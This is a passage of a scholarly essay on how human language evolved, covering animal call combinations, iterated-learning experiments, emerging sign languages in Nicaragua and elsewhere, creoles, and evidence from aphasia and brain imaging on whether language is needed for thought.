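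Either kind of protolanguage could have begun with the hands. The psychologist Michael Corballis and others argue for a gestural origin, partly because apes seem to control their hands more flexibly than their voices. A person who mimes a crouching lion and points at the cave can also be understood without any shared convention. Proponents must explain why nearly all hearing communities now rely on speech. One possible reason is that speech works in the dark and leaves the hands free. The contrast between ape hands and voices has also become less sharp, since Crockford and colleagues report that gorillas, bonobos and chimpanzees vary their sequences of both calls and gestures.

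### What apes and birds combine

If language developed gradually from ape communication, living apes might show some of the early steps. Researchers look in particular for combinations in which one call changes the meaning of another. Berthet (2025), in *Bonobo vocal communication and the evolution of compositionality*, calls a combination trivial if its meaning is the sum of its parts. A "blond dancer", for example, is blond and a dancer. In a non-trivial combination, one part modifies the other, as in "bad dancer", which means someone who dances badly rather than a bad person who dances.

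In the most direct experiment, Toshitaka Suzuki and colleagues tested whether Japanese tits understand their alert-and-recruit sequence by a rule or have memorised it as a signal to mob a predator. They replaced the second call with the recruitment call of the willow tit, a related species that lives in the same woods, and the Japanese tits responded much as they did to their own sequence. Klinedinst doubts that this settles the question. European great tits respond to the mobbing calls of a species they have never met, so Japanese tits may likewise have an inborn response to a general type of sound. He suggests playing the mixed sequence to Japanese tits that have never lived near willow tits.

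Playback experiments in other species have had suggestive results. Southern pied babblers, African birds, often ignore an alert call and slowly approach a recruitment call, but they approach faster when they hear the two in sequence. The New York Times (2025) describes a similar experiment in which chimpanzees glanced over for a few seconds when they heard an "alarm-huu" or a "waa-bark" alone. When they heard both together, some leapt into a tree, as apes typically do when a snake is near.

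In 2025 two studies tried to survey whole repertoires instead of testing one sequence at a time. In *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos* (*Science*), Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend studied 30 wild bonobos in the Democratic Republic of Congo. For each of 735 observations of calls, they noted which of 336 features of the situation were present, such as what the caller was doing and what happened next. They treated two calls within two seconds of each other as a combination, which gave 170 observations of 19 combinations. They then used a statistical method to map the calls, with calls from similar situations close together, and compared the position of each combination with the positions of its parts.

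They concluded that every call type occurs in at least one compositional combination, and that three combinations are non-trivial. In one of these, a high hoot, which they gloss as "pay attention to me", comes before a low hoot, which they gloss as "I am excited". Together the two seem to mean something like "pay attention to me, I am in distress".

Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026), in *Structure without semantics*, dispute this. When they replaced the features with random values and repeated the analysis, it produced at least one significant comparison in 34.5 per cent of 10,000 simulated data sets, when the figure should be about 5 per cent. When they also kept the gaps in the original data, the share rose to 84.3 per cent. They then shuffled the call labels 10,000 times and rebuilt the map each time. In about 26 per cent of the shuffles, the call types were at least as well separated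 as in the real data.

These results seriously weaken the claim about non-trivial combinations, some of which rest on very few observations (only five for the least common). But the shuffling test covers single calls as well as combinations, so taken at face value it would mean that bonobo calls in general have no detectable connection with the situations in which bonobos make them. It seems more likely that the data, with 336 features and 735 observations, are too noisy for this test to detect a connection. The bonobo result is therefore unproven, but Wartel and colleagues have not shown that bonobos lack such combinations.

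The other study, by Cédric Girard-Buttoz and colleagues in *Science Advances*, compared the situations in which wild chimpanzees make single calls with those in which they make pairs. *Challenges and new opportunities in deciphering the meaning of corvid call sequences* illustrates the method with a "ho" followed by a grunt. Chimpanzees make this pair in situations that are more like those in which they make a single ho or grunt than those in which they make any other call, which suggests that the pair adds the two meanings together.

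Klinedinst notes two patterns in the chimpanzee data that could indicate rules for combining calls. In the first, chimpanzees use a pair of calls in only some of the situations in which they use one of them, as if the other call narrowed its meaning. In the second, they use a pair only in situations shared by both calls. Each pattern has only one unambiguous example, and one would also expect the second pattern if each call simply contributed its own message.

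Even on a generous reading, these systems lack most of what the lion warnings require. Klinedinst finds no general rule in the bonobo data for deriving a combination's meaning from its parts, like the rule that lets "bad" combine with "dancer", "singer" or any new noun. Nor has anyone shown an ape in the wild putting one combination inside another. The parts are also not quite words. Jackendoff points out that a monkey can give a leopard call when it sees a leopard but cannot use the call to ask whether anyone has seen one lately. Animals thus seem to have developed a kind of pairing without the flexible words that come before it in his scheme. Ape combinations may therefore be a separate development, not the first stage of human language.

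Surbeck and Townsend draw a stronger conclusion. In the University of Zurich's *Bonobos combine calls*, Townsend says the study suggests that our ancestors used compositionality extensively at least 7 million years ago. That inference depends on the bonobo result holding up and on the ability having come from a common ancestor, but the birds show that something similar can evolve independently.

### The last step

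Even a complete sequence of useful stages would not show that language evolved through them. In *Language evolution without evolution* (2003), a commentary on Jackendoff, Bickerton doubts that the stages are independent and objects that Jackendoff does not explain what made them adaptive. A theory with fewer stages is simpler and, in his view, fits better with the large discontinuities in human cognitive evolution. There are no recordings of protolanguage, and every supposed remnant comes from people who already have full language.

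The ladder also seems to leave a gap at the top, because a language either had a longest sentence or did not, however many devices its speakers had. Berwick once denied that any syntax could exist between none and the full modern kind.

Berwick claims that intermediate stages are impossible. Gradualists can refute this with one workable example, without showing what happened. Progovac's verb-noun grammar is a candidate because it combines words into meaningful phrases without nesting.

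Gradualists can also argue that the last step was small. Suppose a language allowed "cave near tree" but required a single noun after "near". If speakers began to allow a phrase in that position, they could say "cave near [tree near river]", then "cave near [tree near [river near camp]]", and so on without limit. At first, though, they would gain only a slightly better way to say which cave they meant. Pinker and Bloom similarly note that two very simple rules are enough for recursion, and that people need it even to say "I think he left".

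Jackendoff and Pinker (2005), in *The nature of the language faculty and its implications*, go further and reject the idea that language has a single combining operation at its core. In their view, the ability to combine is spread across words and constructions, each with its own pattern, so it need not have arrived all at once.

Berwick and Chomsky would reply that a mind able to put a phrase after "near" must already have Merge, and that the restriction to single nouns was only a habit. They may be right, in which case the mutation happened earlier and the move from nouns to phrases after "near" needed no genetic change. Speakers could have extended the pattern themselves, and their children could then have learned it as a rule.

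## Grammar that forms within a few generations of learners

Much of grammar could have formed through the habits of speakers and the guesses of their children, without any gene that specified it. On this third view of how language arose, people evolved the ability to learn signals from one another and the desire to use them. Grammar then developed as each generation learned the language of the one before.

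Arnon, Carmel and colleagues (2025) give the current version of this idea in *What enables human language*. They hold that language depends on several capacities with separate evolutionary histories, combined with cultural transmission. They examine three of these capacities: copying new sounds, finding and extending patterns, and the drive to share information. Songbirds, whales and some bats can copy new sounds, but apes mostly cannot. They think that other species may have many of the necessary abilities and that only the combination is unique to humans. They expect some of these abilities to be hundreds of thousands of years old, perhaps millions, even if languages like today's are recent.

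Genetic and cultural evolution can also reinforce each other. If a group's signals grow more complex, people who easily learn complex signals gain an advantage, and their descendants can then sustain even more complex signals.

Arnon and colleagues call "silver bullet" explanations untenable in light of modern biology, meaning those that credit language to one factor such as a single mutation. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks one mutation produced all of language. It is less effective against Berwick and Chomsky, who agree that many steps came before Merge, because Merge itself could still have arisen in a single step. In the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *The interaction of biology and culture* (2025), Arnon says the group did not set out to offer its own explanation of how language evolved. The framework is therefore mostly a research programme, and its value depends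 on how much of grammar can come from culture.

### Languages that change to suit their learners

Almost everyone learns a language from people who learned it from others, a process researchers call iterated learning. In computer models, languages become more regular and easier to learn over the generations, although no learner tries to improve them. Bickerton was unimpressed by the models and compared them to looking for lost car keys under the street lamps. Kirby, Cornish and Smith therefore tested the process on people in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2008).

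The researchers told university students they would learn an alien language. It had 27 words, each for a different picture. Each picture showed a square, circle or triangle that was black, blue or red and moved horizontally, bounced or spiralled. The first student's words were random strings of two to four syllables, so their form gave no clue to their meaning.

Each student saw 14 of the pictures with their words several times, then typed a word for each of the 27. These answers became the language for the next student, who again saw only about half of it. No student knew that the words came from another participant, and many did not notice that the test included pictures they had never seen. Kirby and his colleagues ran four such chains, each with ten students.

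Each student's error was the number of letters by which their words differed from the previous student's, scaled from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). On average, error fell by 0.75 between the first generation and the last. Towards the end of some chains, students could reproduce all 27 words perfectly, including those they had not seen, because the languages had become regular. By the eighth generation of one chain, everything that moved horizontally was "tuge" and everything that spiralled was "poi", while the words for bouncing objects depended on their shape.

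These languages had also become much less useful. The four chains began with 27 words each and ended with two, four, five and four, so a speaker could no longer say whether an object was red or blue.

The researchers ran a second experiment with four new chains and one change. If a student had given several pictures the same word, the next student saw that word with only one of them. This kept ambiguous words from spreading, much as a word that confuses listeners might die out in conversation. Error still fell, by 0.43 on average, but the chains ended with 16, 12, 12 and 23 words. By the ninth generation of one chain, each word consisted of a piece for colour, a piece for shape and a piece for movement, except for one irregular word, "renana", for a bouncing red circle.

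A language whose words are built from parts can be passed on even when each learner sees only some of the words. Suppose a student is taught the words for 14 of 27 pictures, which combine three colours, three shapes and three movements. If the words are unrelated, the student cannot know the other 13. If the words are built from parts, there are only nine parts to learn, and a random set of 14 pictures includes every colour, shape and movement more than 99.8 per cent of the time. Kirby, Griffiths and Smith (2014), in *Iterated learning and the evolution of language*, call this limit on what each learner sees a bottleneck. When it is narrow, arbitrary lists are lost and rules that a learner can infer from a small sample survive.

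The students already spoke a language in which words combine, and they may have imposed its habits on the alien one. Kirby and colleagues reply that this cannot fully explain the results, because the same kind of students produced ambiguous languages in one experiment and languages with parts in the other. That difference shows that the conditions of learning determined which kind of pattern developed, but not that a creature without language would have found either pattern. The alien languages had only 27 meanings and no way to put one phrase inside another, so the experiment is good evidence that culture can produce words with meaningful parts but no evidence that it can produce recursion.

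### How much the genes need to specify

If culture can shape grammar this much, inborn preferences for particular kinds of grammar need not be strong. Suppose each learner picks up a language from one person in the generation before, and the language puts either the verb or the object first. Learners mistake a verb-first language for an object-first one 5 per cent of the time and make the opposite mistake 1 per cent of the time. Every learner is at least 95 per cent reliable, so the preference would be hard to detect in any one of them. But after many generations, about five out of six such lines of learners will have an object-first language, whatever order they started with. A linguist who saw only this result might take it for a strong inborn rule.

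Arnon and colleagues describe a model that also includes biological evolution. Genes set the learners' preferences, and people who communicate better leave more descendants. Inborn preferences tend to weaken in the model because culture lets a weak preference produce much the same languages as a strong one. A strong preference therefore brings little extra benefit, and mutations can weaken it.

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, by contrast, learning helped inborn settings to spread. The useful brain circuit was fixed in advance, and each individual had to find it alone. A language, however, can change to suit its learners. Universal features of grammar are therefore weaker evidence for detailed genetic instructions than they seem, though learners may still need some special ability, such as forming groups inside groups.

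### What a deaf child invents alone

Participants in laboratory studies of new languages already have a language, a weakness that real cases avoid. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* distinguishes three processes in the creation of a sign language: isolated people improvise, they interact once they meet, and newcomers learn what the others have made.

The home sign that deaf children improvise is more systematic than their hearing parents' gestures. Almeida-Silva, Nitschke and colleagues (2025), in *Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil*, cite the psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow's finding that the parents' gestures for a thing vary from one occasion to the next. Once the child has settled on a sign for a thing, the child uses it consistently. According to *Deaf homesigners can create the foundations of phonetics and phonology*, the children also form distinct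 handshapes even when they point, while their mothers' handshapes are distinct mainly in gestures with a fixed meaning, such as a thumbs-up.

Deaf children in the United States, China, Turkey and Nicaragua also put their signs in a consistent order. They sign the object before the action, as in "grape eat". English and Mandarin speakers normally put the verb first, so the children cannot have taken this order from the speech around them.

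The order does not have to come from an inborn grammar, though. Hearing adults communicating only with their hands seem to be influenced only slightly, if at all, by the word order of their own language. *Order of the major constituents in sign languages* describes an experiment in which their order depended on the kind of event: they put the verb last when someone handled an existing object, but before the object when someone made a new one. A homesigner's order could likewise begin as a natural way to present an event, and become a rule only when other people learn it as one.

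Home sign rarely develops that far because hardly anyone learns it as a language. Brentari, Goldin-Meadow and colleagues (2024), in *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*, note that hearing relatives respond with their own signs and gestures but do not fully adopt the deaf person's vocabulary or grammar. Most deaf people in Nicaragua are still in this position.

### A new language in Managua

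Before the 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with each other. Most stayed at home, the few schools and clinics were small, and pupils seldom met outside class. No sign language formed among them. In 1974 a school in Managua began with 25 deaf pupils, and by 1983 it had 251. The teachers used Spanish, with little success, but the children signed to each other in the playground and on the bus. By the mid-1980s, deaf teenagers were also meeting at weekends. Their different home signs developed into a shared language, Nicaraguan Sign Language.

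New children arrived every year, learned the language from the older ones, and changed it. Changes in the grammar spread among children under about ten or twelve and to the younger children who came after them, but not to adults. The youngest signers are the most fluent. People who joined early still sign roughly as they did as children, so researchers can get an idea of the language's earlier stages by studying them.

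Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (2004), in *Children creating core properties of language*, compared three cohorts of deaf Nicaraguans, ten in each, who had joined the signing community before 1984, between 1984 and 1993, or after 1993. All had been signing since the age of six or younger. Each watched a cartoon and told the story to a friend. In one scene, a cat that has swallowed a bowling ball wobbles down a steep street. The researchers also filmed ten hearing Nicaraguans telling the story in Spanish and studied their gestures.

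The cat's movement has a manner, rolling, and a path, downwards. The two happen at once, and a person can show both with one hand movement, but English puts them in separate words, as in "rolling down". Senghas and colleagues counted how often people showed manner and path in one hand movement and how often they used separate movements.

| Group | Manner and path in one movement | Manner and path in separate movements |
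|---|---|---|
| Hearing speakers, gestures | 100 per cent | 0 per cent |
| First cohort | 73 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Second cohort | 32 per cent | 78 per cent |
| Third cohort | 38 per cent | 73 per cent |

Some expressions contained both forms, so a row can add up to more than 100 per cent.

Separate signs lose some information, because "roll, descend" could also mean that the cat rolled and then went down. But signers can reuse "roll" for something that is not descending, or "descend" for something that is not rolling. Some also removed the ambiguity by signing "roll descend roll", where the repeated sign encloses the other and shows that the two happened together. Senghas and colleagues add that such a group can go inside another of the same kind, as in "waddle [roll descend roll] waddle". This looks like hierarchical structure, and it never appeared in the hearing speakers' gestures.

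Senghas and colleagues conclude that children tend to break an event into pieces and arrange the pieces in sequence, even when the people around them do neither. The first cohort never fully adopted what the second cohort did, so the researchers think teenagers had largely lost this ability.

The samples were small, and the only significant or nearly significant differences reported between pairs of groups were between hearing speakers and the later cohorts. The study is therefore weaker evidence of a change from the first cohort to the second than the percentages suggest. *The Developmental Trajectory of Combinatorial Patterning in Nicaraguan Sign Language* (Getz, 2015) argues that a combinatorial system requires splitting an event into two signs, but that signers who do this could be making two small statements in succession. The enclosing pattern is better evidence of such a system because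 the arrangement has its own meaning, but signers in all three cohorts used it. If it is a piece of grammar, it did not need a second generation to form.

Later work also makes the change look less abrupt. In a mixed form, a signer shows manner and path together and then adds a sign for just one of them. Brentari and colleagues report that this form begins among homesigners, is most common in the first cohort and is rare in the second. The homesigners in that comparison were Turkish children, and according to *Simultaneous structures in sign languages*, they still showed manner and path in a single movement for about half the events.

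Brentari and colleagues asked four homesigners, four members of the first cohort and four of the second to describe scenes such as a person putting several pens on a table. All three groups marked the presence of a person, for example with a hand that seemed to grip the pen, and repeated a movement to show that there were several pens. The second cohort was more likely than the others to spread this information over several verbs. Both kinds of marker thus existed before there was a community, and people later changed how they arranged them.

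Established sign languages often express several meanings in one movement, and spoken languages fuse separate words into single ones over centuries, so separate signs are not a more advanced stage that every language reaches. Within about twenty years of the first large classes in Managua, the sign language there had acquired parts that people could rearrange.

### Features that need other people

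The Nicaraguan comparisons allow Arnon and colleagues to sort features of grammar by the social conditions in which they appear.

| Social setting | Features that appear |
|---|---|
| One deaf child in a hearing family | A consistent order of signs, and some grouping of signs into larger units |
| Homesigners who have met each other | A stable vocabulary that the group shares |
| Children who learn from earlier signers | Regular use of locations in space to show that several signs concern the same person or thing |

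A deaf person's social setting therefore matters a great deal for grammar. Late exposure to language also seems to delay reasoning about other people's mistaken beliefs, and *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* cites deaf Nicaraguans as an extreme case of late exposure.

Al-Sayyid Bedouin Sign Language shows that a shared vocabulary can be slow to settle even in a community that signs every day. It arose in a Bedouin village in Israel, where about 3.5 per cent of people are deaf, far more than usual, and hearing villagers sign too. Studies of such young sign languages find that they tend to put the verb last, as homesigners do. But signers in Al-Sayyid vary widely in how they produce the same sign. Members of the same family tend to share variants, which linguists who study the village call "familylects".

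This variation limits how a sign language can tell words apart. English distinguishes "bat" from "pat" by a single sound that has no meaning of its own. A sign language can do the same with handshape, but only if signers agree closely on the shapes. Such pairs are scarce in sign languages, especially new ones. A community can therefore have a regular word order before it has settled the small contrasts that keep a large vocabulary distinct.

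Cena, the sign language of the Brazilian village of Várzea Queimada, developed differently. The first deaf villager on record was born in 1932. The village now has 34 documented deaf residents, about the same share of the population as in Al-Sayyid, and they had no contact with Brazil's national sign language until 1998. Almeida-Silva and colleagues find that signs are fairly uniform across the village and have helped to compile a dictionary of 247 of them. They suggest that the community is too small for separate family versions to develop. Al-Sayyid had about 130 deaf people in 2012, and families with several deaf members can keep their own forms. So the order in which features appear depends on who signs with whom as well as on time.

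Almeida-Silva and colleagues attribute Cena both to an inborn predisposition for grammar and to the intense interaction between deaf children and their families. The claim about interaction is better supported. Cena did not need an existing language to form, but a general talent for finding patterns, combined with three generations of use, could also explain its grammar.

### Creoles and the inborn grammar

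Long before these studies, Bickerton looked for an inborn grammar in creoles. These languages arose mostly in European colonies, especially on plantations, where slave owners brought together people with no common language. On Bickerton's account, the adults spoke a pidgin with few words and hardly any grammar. Their children had no full language to copy, so they filled the gaps from a genetic blueprint, which he called the bioprogram. This would explain why creoles on different continents resemble each other, for example in their subject-verb-object word order. It would also mean that creoles have something like the grammar humans began with.

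Damián Blasi, Susanne Maria Michaelis and Martin Haspelmath tested this in 2017 by comparing 48 creoles with 111 other languages on 41 features of grammar. Creoles resembled each other enough that a statistical program could pick out 92 per cent of them, and 96 per cent of the languages it classed as creoles were creoles. But most creoles drew their words from a few Western European languages and often took grammar from West African languages, so they would resemble each other without any blueprint.

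The order of possessor and possession illustrates this. English can put the possessor first, as in "the man's house", while French puts it second, as in "la maison de l'homme". Among 24 creoles with mainly Germanic vocabulary, 13 put the possessor first, three put it second and eight do both. Among 23 with vocabulary from Romance languages such as French and Portuguese, 19 put it second. The program also misclassified English and Yoruba, a West African language, as creoles. No feature in the comparison was shared by creoles generally and absent from their source languages, as an inborn default might be. Sranan Tongo, a creole of Suriname with mainly English vocabulary, even preserves complications from its other source languages that English lacks.

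When the researchers kept only features with no detectable link to ancestry, the program still found 85 per cent of the creoles, though it also misclassified more of the other languages. They suspect that ancestry explains these features too. For example, nearly all the European source languages have prepositions, so creoles would have them whichever European language they drew on, and a test that looks for differences between groups would not detect the link. This is plausible but unproven, and the data cover some parts of grammar, such as word structure, rather thinly.

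In the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *Humans Learn Complex Grammatical Patterns Even in Extremely Challenging Circumstances*, Haspelmath concludes that there is no evidence that creoles went through a pidgin stage. The comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because some creoles coexisted with their source languages for a long time and could have lost grammar in a pidgin stage, then borrowed it back. The comparison does remove Bickerton's main reason for thinking that children supplied the grammar themselves. It also makes creoles poor evidence that grammar can form quickly from almost nothing, since their first speakers had grammars to inherit. The deaf communities are much better evidence of that.

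### From new languages back to early humans

The deaf people of Managua had modern human brains, and so did their grandparents, who had no sign language. The emergence of their sign language in the 1970s therefore doesn't show when the capacity for language evolved. It is consistent with a capacity that is 100,000 years old or a million years old.

Animal experiments give some idea of what brains contribute. A zebra finch that grows up without hearing others sings a harsh, abnormal song. When young finches learn from such a bird, and others learn from them, the song becomes normal for the species within a few generations. The change required transmission, but the birds' own preferences seem to have determined which song they ended up with. Baboons do not naturally pass on signals by copying, but when experimenters rewarded them for reproducing patterns on a screen and gave one baboon's output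 to the next, the patterns became more systematic. Monkeys can evidently produce order through transmission if they are given a reason to copy. The patterns had no meanings, though, so the result falls well short of grammar.

Sign languages and transmission chains are stronger evidence against the argument from design. People can evidently develop grammatical devices of the kind that Pinker and Bloom credited to natural selection within decades. A grammar can then look well designed because generations of learners dropped whatever they could not learn or use. Selection may still have been necessary for the abilities that make this possible, but we no longer need to find a gene, or even a long series of genetic steps, for each device.

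Senghas and colleagues suggest that culture and the way children learn influenced each other. Once languages had separate parts, children who tended to look for parts learned them more easily, and selection strengthened that tendency. Later languages were then bound to have parts, because children would create them. Senghas and colleagues regard their results as incompatible with theories in which these properties developed purely through culture, without affecting how children learn. In laboratory studies, adults who convey an event without speaking also prefer a single movement at first, but they separate manner and path as the gestures pass along a chain of learners. So the tendency is not confined to children, although these adults all had a language already.

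These findings give Berwick and Chomsky's theory some support. If use and learning account for the devices that Pinker and Bloom listed, less had to evolve biologically, as Berwick and Chomsky's theory requires. The grouping of signs into larger units also appears in home sign, before any transmission, so it is a better candidate for an inborn ability than anything that only later cohorts developed.

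The new sign languages also show that a language can appear abruptly without a recent genetic change. Between 1970 and 1990, Nicaraguans' genes did not change, but more deaf children began to meet every day, and a language followed. In prehistory, larger groups or more regular contact between groups could have had a similar effect on people who had long been able to learn a full language. The comparison is imperfect, because few hearing children in a band of foragers could have been as isolated as a deaf child in a hearing family. Still, if language did develop suddenly, that alone would not be evidence of a mutation.

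The speed of these cases is a problem for Berwick and Chomsky's idea that Merge served private thought before anyone connected it to speech or signs. Modern children with this capacity turn it into a shared language within a few years of meeting each other. A gap of thousands of years between the capacity and the first languages is therefore hard to believe, unless early carriers of Merge lacked something that deaf children in Managua had, such as a strong wish to tell each other things.

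## Whether language made open-ended thought possible

Several theories, including Berwick and Chomsky's idea that Merge first served private thought, hold that language changed what a single mind could think as well as what people could tell each other. If any of these theories is right, syntax was a threshold within the individual. It would have let people join concepts freely into new thoughts, which people without it could not do, however good their memory or eyesight.

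Chomsky makes the broadest claim, that a severe deficit of language would bring a severe deficit of thought (quoted in The New York Times, 2024). Bickerton argued in *Language and Human Behavior* (1995) that animals think well about what is in front of them, but only a mind with syntax can think at length about things that are absent.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers and the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke make narrower claims. Both think the mind contains separate systems, each handling one kind of information, such as the shape of a place or the number of things in it. Carruthers argues that because people can talk about all of these subjects, they combine information from different systems in silent sentences. Spelke holds that infants and other animals share many of these systems with adults, and that children learn to combine them by learning phrases.

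Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli proposed a different explanation in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008). They argue that animals can respond to relations they perceive, such as one stone being bigger than another, but only humans reason about relations between relations, for example that a glove is to a hand as a sock is to a foot. On their view, this ability supports grammar as well as human reasoning about causes and other minds, so language is one expression of it and not its source.

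Some chimpanzees seem able to do a simple version of this. In the usual test, an animal sees two identical objects and must choose another pair of identical objects over a pair of different ones. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that chimpanzees trained to use tokens, but not trained in language, judged relations between relations as well as Sarah, a chimpanzee with language training. Symbols may therefore help with relational reasoning even without syntax. Penn and his colleagues doubt that the test requires such reasoning, because an animal could match the pairs by how varied each one looks.

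### The blue wall

Spelke's best-known evidence comes from experiments on how people and animals find their bearings. The psychologist Ken Cheng let rats find food in a corner of a rectangular box, disoriented them, and let them search again. If the food was in a corner with a long wall on its left and a short wall on its right, the diagonally opposite corner had the same arrangement, so the rats could not tell the two apart by the shape of the box. Cheng also put markings in the box that distinguished the two corners, but the rats went to the wrong one about as often as the right one.

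Linda Hermer and Spelke ran a version for young children, described in *The Developmental Trajectories of Children's Reorientation to Global and Local Properties*, in a room 4 feet by 6.25 feet with three white walls and one blue one. They hid a toy in a corner and disoriented the child. Like the rats, the children searched the two matching corners equally often, although the blue wall distinguished the correct one. Adults used the blue wall to choose the right corner. According to *A new biomarker to examine the role of hippocampal function*, children typically make this error until about the age of six. Children acquire spatial terms at around five or six, though with much variation, according to *Does Spatial Locative Comprehension Predict Landmark-Based Navigation?*

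In 1999 Spelke and two colleagues tested adults who repeated a recorded passage aloud as they heard it. These adults searched like rats and young children, while adults who clapped along to a rhythm instead still used the blue wall. The researchers concluded that people need a phrase such as "left of the blue wall" to combine the shape of a room with the colour of its walls, and that repeating speech had prevented the adults from forming one.

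This interpretation has not held up well. When other researchers used a larger room, 8 feet by 12 feet, young children did use the coloured wall. Room size does not affect a child's grammar, so a missing phrase cannot explain the failure in the small room. *The role of learning and environmental geometry in landmark-based spatial reorientation* notes that various animal species, which have no language, also combine landmarks with the shape of a space, and that the rats had failed without repeated experience.

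Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe repeated the experiment with adults in 2008. Repeating speech made adults ignore the wall only when nobody had told them what the task would be. A spatial task without speech disrupted them at least as much, and neither task disrupted them in a larger room. So the original result seems to reflect divided attention in a small room more than a lack of words.

### Arithmetic without grammar

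If people think in sentences, losing the ability to understand and produce sentences should impair their thinking. Strokes and infections sometimes destroy much of the left side of the brain and cause severe aphasia, a loss of language.

In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested three men with severe aphasia. The men could still match many single words to pictures, but their grammar was so damaged that they could not tell "the man killed the lion" from "the lion killed the man". The researchers then gave them arithmetic with a similar structure. For example, 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same numbers in different roles. In 36 ÷ (3 × 2), the brackets form a unit inside a larger one, and anyone who ignores them and works from left to right gets 24 instead of 6.

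| Task | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding spoken sentences with reversible roles, out of 100 (guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Subtraction with the numbers in either order, out of 40 | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Division with the numbers in either order, out of 40 | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Calculations in which brackets change the answer, out of 64 | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The men made mistakes with brackets, but they rarely just calculated from left to right: S.A. did so four times, P.R. twice and S.O. once. They also understood that a rule can apply without end. They were asked for a number between 1 and 2, then a bigger one still below 2, and so on. On a similar problem, S.O. gave answers such as 2.99, 2.995 and 2.997. S.A. and S.O. had trouble with spoken or written number words but handled digits perfectly, so they were probably not calculating in words.

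Varley and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and grammar may use separate mechanisms, or that they may share one that the men could no longer use for words and sentences. Chomsky could accept the second explanation and call the shared mechanism Merge.

Other people with severe aphasia have kept other kinds of reasoning. One man who had lost his grammar still understood that someone who has not looked inside a familiar container will expect its usual contents, even when it holds something else. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, list cases of intact causal reasoning, planning and understanding of events. They also cite a study in which people with severe aphasia could still reorient themselves.

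### Brain areas for language and for reasoning

Researchers can study the same question in healthy people with brain imaging. They find each person's language areas by comparing responses to sentences with responses to lists of made-up words, then measure activity in those areas during other tasks. The language areas, mostly on the left side of the brain, respond to speech, writing and signing, and to both word meanings and sentence structure. Fedorenko and colleagues report that they are largely inactive during arithmetic, logic, reading computer code and thinking about what other people believe, which rely on other networks.

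Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, combined brain imaging with tests of people with aphasia. In one task, people saw how a hidden rule changed lists of numbers, for example [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7], and had to work out the rule. The language areas responded slightly more when people were finding a rule than when they were applying one, but this difference was about a sixth as large as the difference between responses to sentences and to made-up words. In another task, people judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. The language areas were active because people had to read the sentences, but they were no more active when the logic was harder.

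Kean and colleagues also tested two people with severe aphasia, S.A., by then 78, and G.S. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, and neither score differed significantly from those of healthy people. Both scored well above the average for their age on puzzles that involved completing a pattern of shapes. Two people are a small sample, but each is a counterexample to the claim that adults need working grammar to reason in these ways.

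Having syntax also does not guarantee good reasoning. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome can have close to typical language along with intellectual disability.

These findings would be weaker if the language areas handled only part of the brain's language processing. Drijvers, Small and Skipper argue in a published letter that natural conversation involves regions across the whole brain, which vary with context, and that averaging over artificial tasks hides them. This could explain why the language areas are inactive during a reasoning task, but not S.A.'s scores. However, activity in the language areas does not prove that a task needs them. They respond when healthy people think about pictures of events, yet people with severe aphasia do just as well on such tasks.

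### Language as a tool for communication

Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is mainly for communication, and they cite the design of languages as evidence. Common words tend to be short, which saves speakers effort. Languages also tend to keep related words close together, like "five" and "apples" in "Lana ate five apples", which makes sentences easier to produce and understand. In a study of 37 languages, related words were closer together than they would be if word order were random.

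The evidence from ambiguity is more contested. Chomsky has argued that a system designed for communication would avoid ambiguity. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that thoughts do not seem ambiguous, so a language of thought should not be either. In communication, listeners can use context to fill in what is missing, and speakers can reuse short words for several meanings.

This evidence is less damaging to Berwick and Chomsky's theory than the evidence from aphasia. They hold that word order belongs only to speech and sign, as does ambiguity, which arises when two different structures produce the same string of words. They could therefore agree that communication shaped everything people hear and still maintain that the underlying structures serve thought.

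Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, defends Chomsky's side. He defines language as an internal system, built on Merge, that creates thoughts, and he objects that Fedorenko and colleagues never define "language", "thought" or "communication". He also denies that the location of brain activity can show what language is for.

The complaint about definitions is partly fair, because if "language" means Merge, tests of sentences may miss it. But Merge would have to keep working in S.A. despite having little remaining connection to S.A.'s words and sentences. A defender who accepts this is claiming that a general ability to build structures made human thought possible. That claim no longer gives language a special role, and it is close to Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli's.

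### Building an ability and using it

A stronger reply is that people may need language to acquire an ability but not to use it afterwards. As the British Psychological Society pointed out in its report on Varley's study, the three men were not born with brain damage. They had learned arithmetic with their language intact.

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) argue in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that abilities in separate brain areas need not have separate causes, because language processing can become specialised with practice while the knowledge people gained through language is stored elsewhere in the brain. They think words carry much of this knowledge. Almost anyone can learn number words, for example, though very few people could invent them. In experiments, people also learn categories more easily when the categories have names.

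Lupyan and colleagues add that some people with aphasia have trouble reasoning, or seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. Kean and colleagues answer that a stroke that damages language areas often damages neighbouring areas too, so one person who reasons normally without language is more informative than many who lose both abilities. This answer is convincing for adults, but it does not address childhood, and Kean and colleagues agree that their study did not test how people learn to reason.

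Fedorenko and colleagues reply that language and reasoning already use separate brain areas in young children, and that deaf people who grow up with little language can still learn mathematics and reason about causes and relations. The second reply is stronger, because language could help reasoning develop even if the two use separate areas. The researchers acknowledge that missing out on language harms many kinds of thinking, but attribute the harm to the loss of a vital source of information.

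### Learning what others believe

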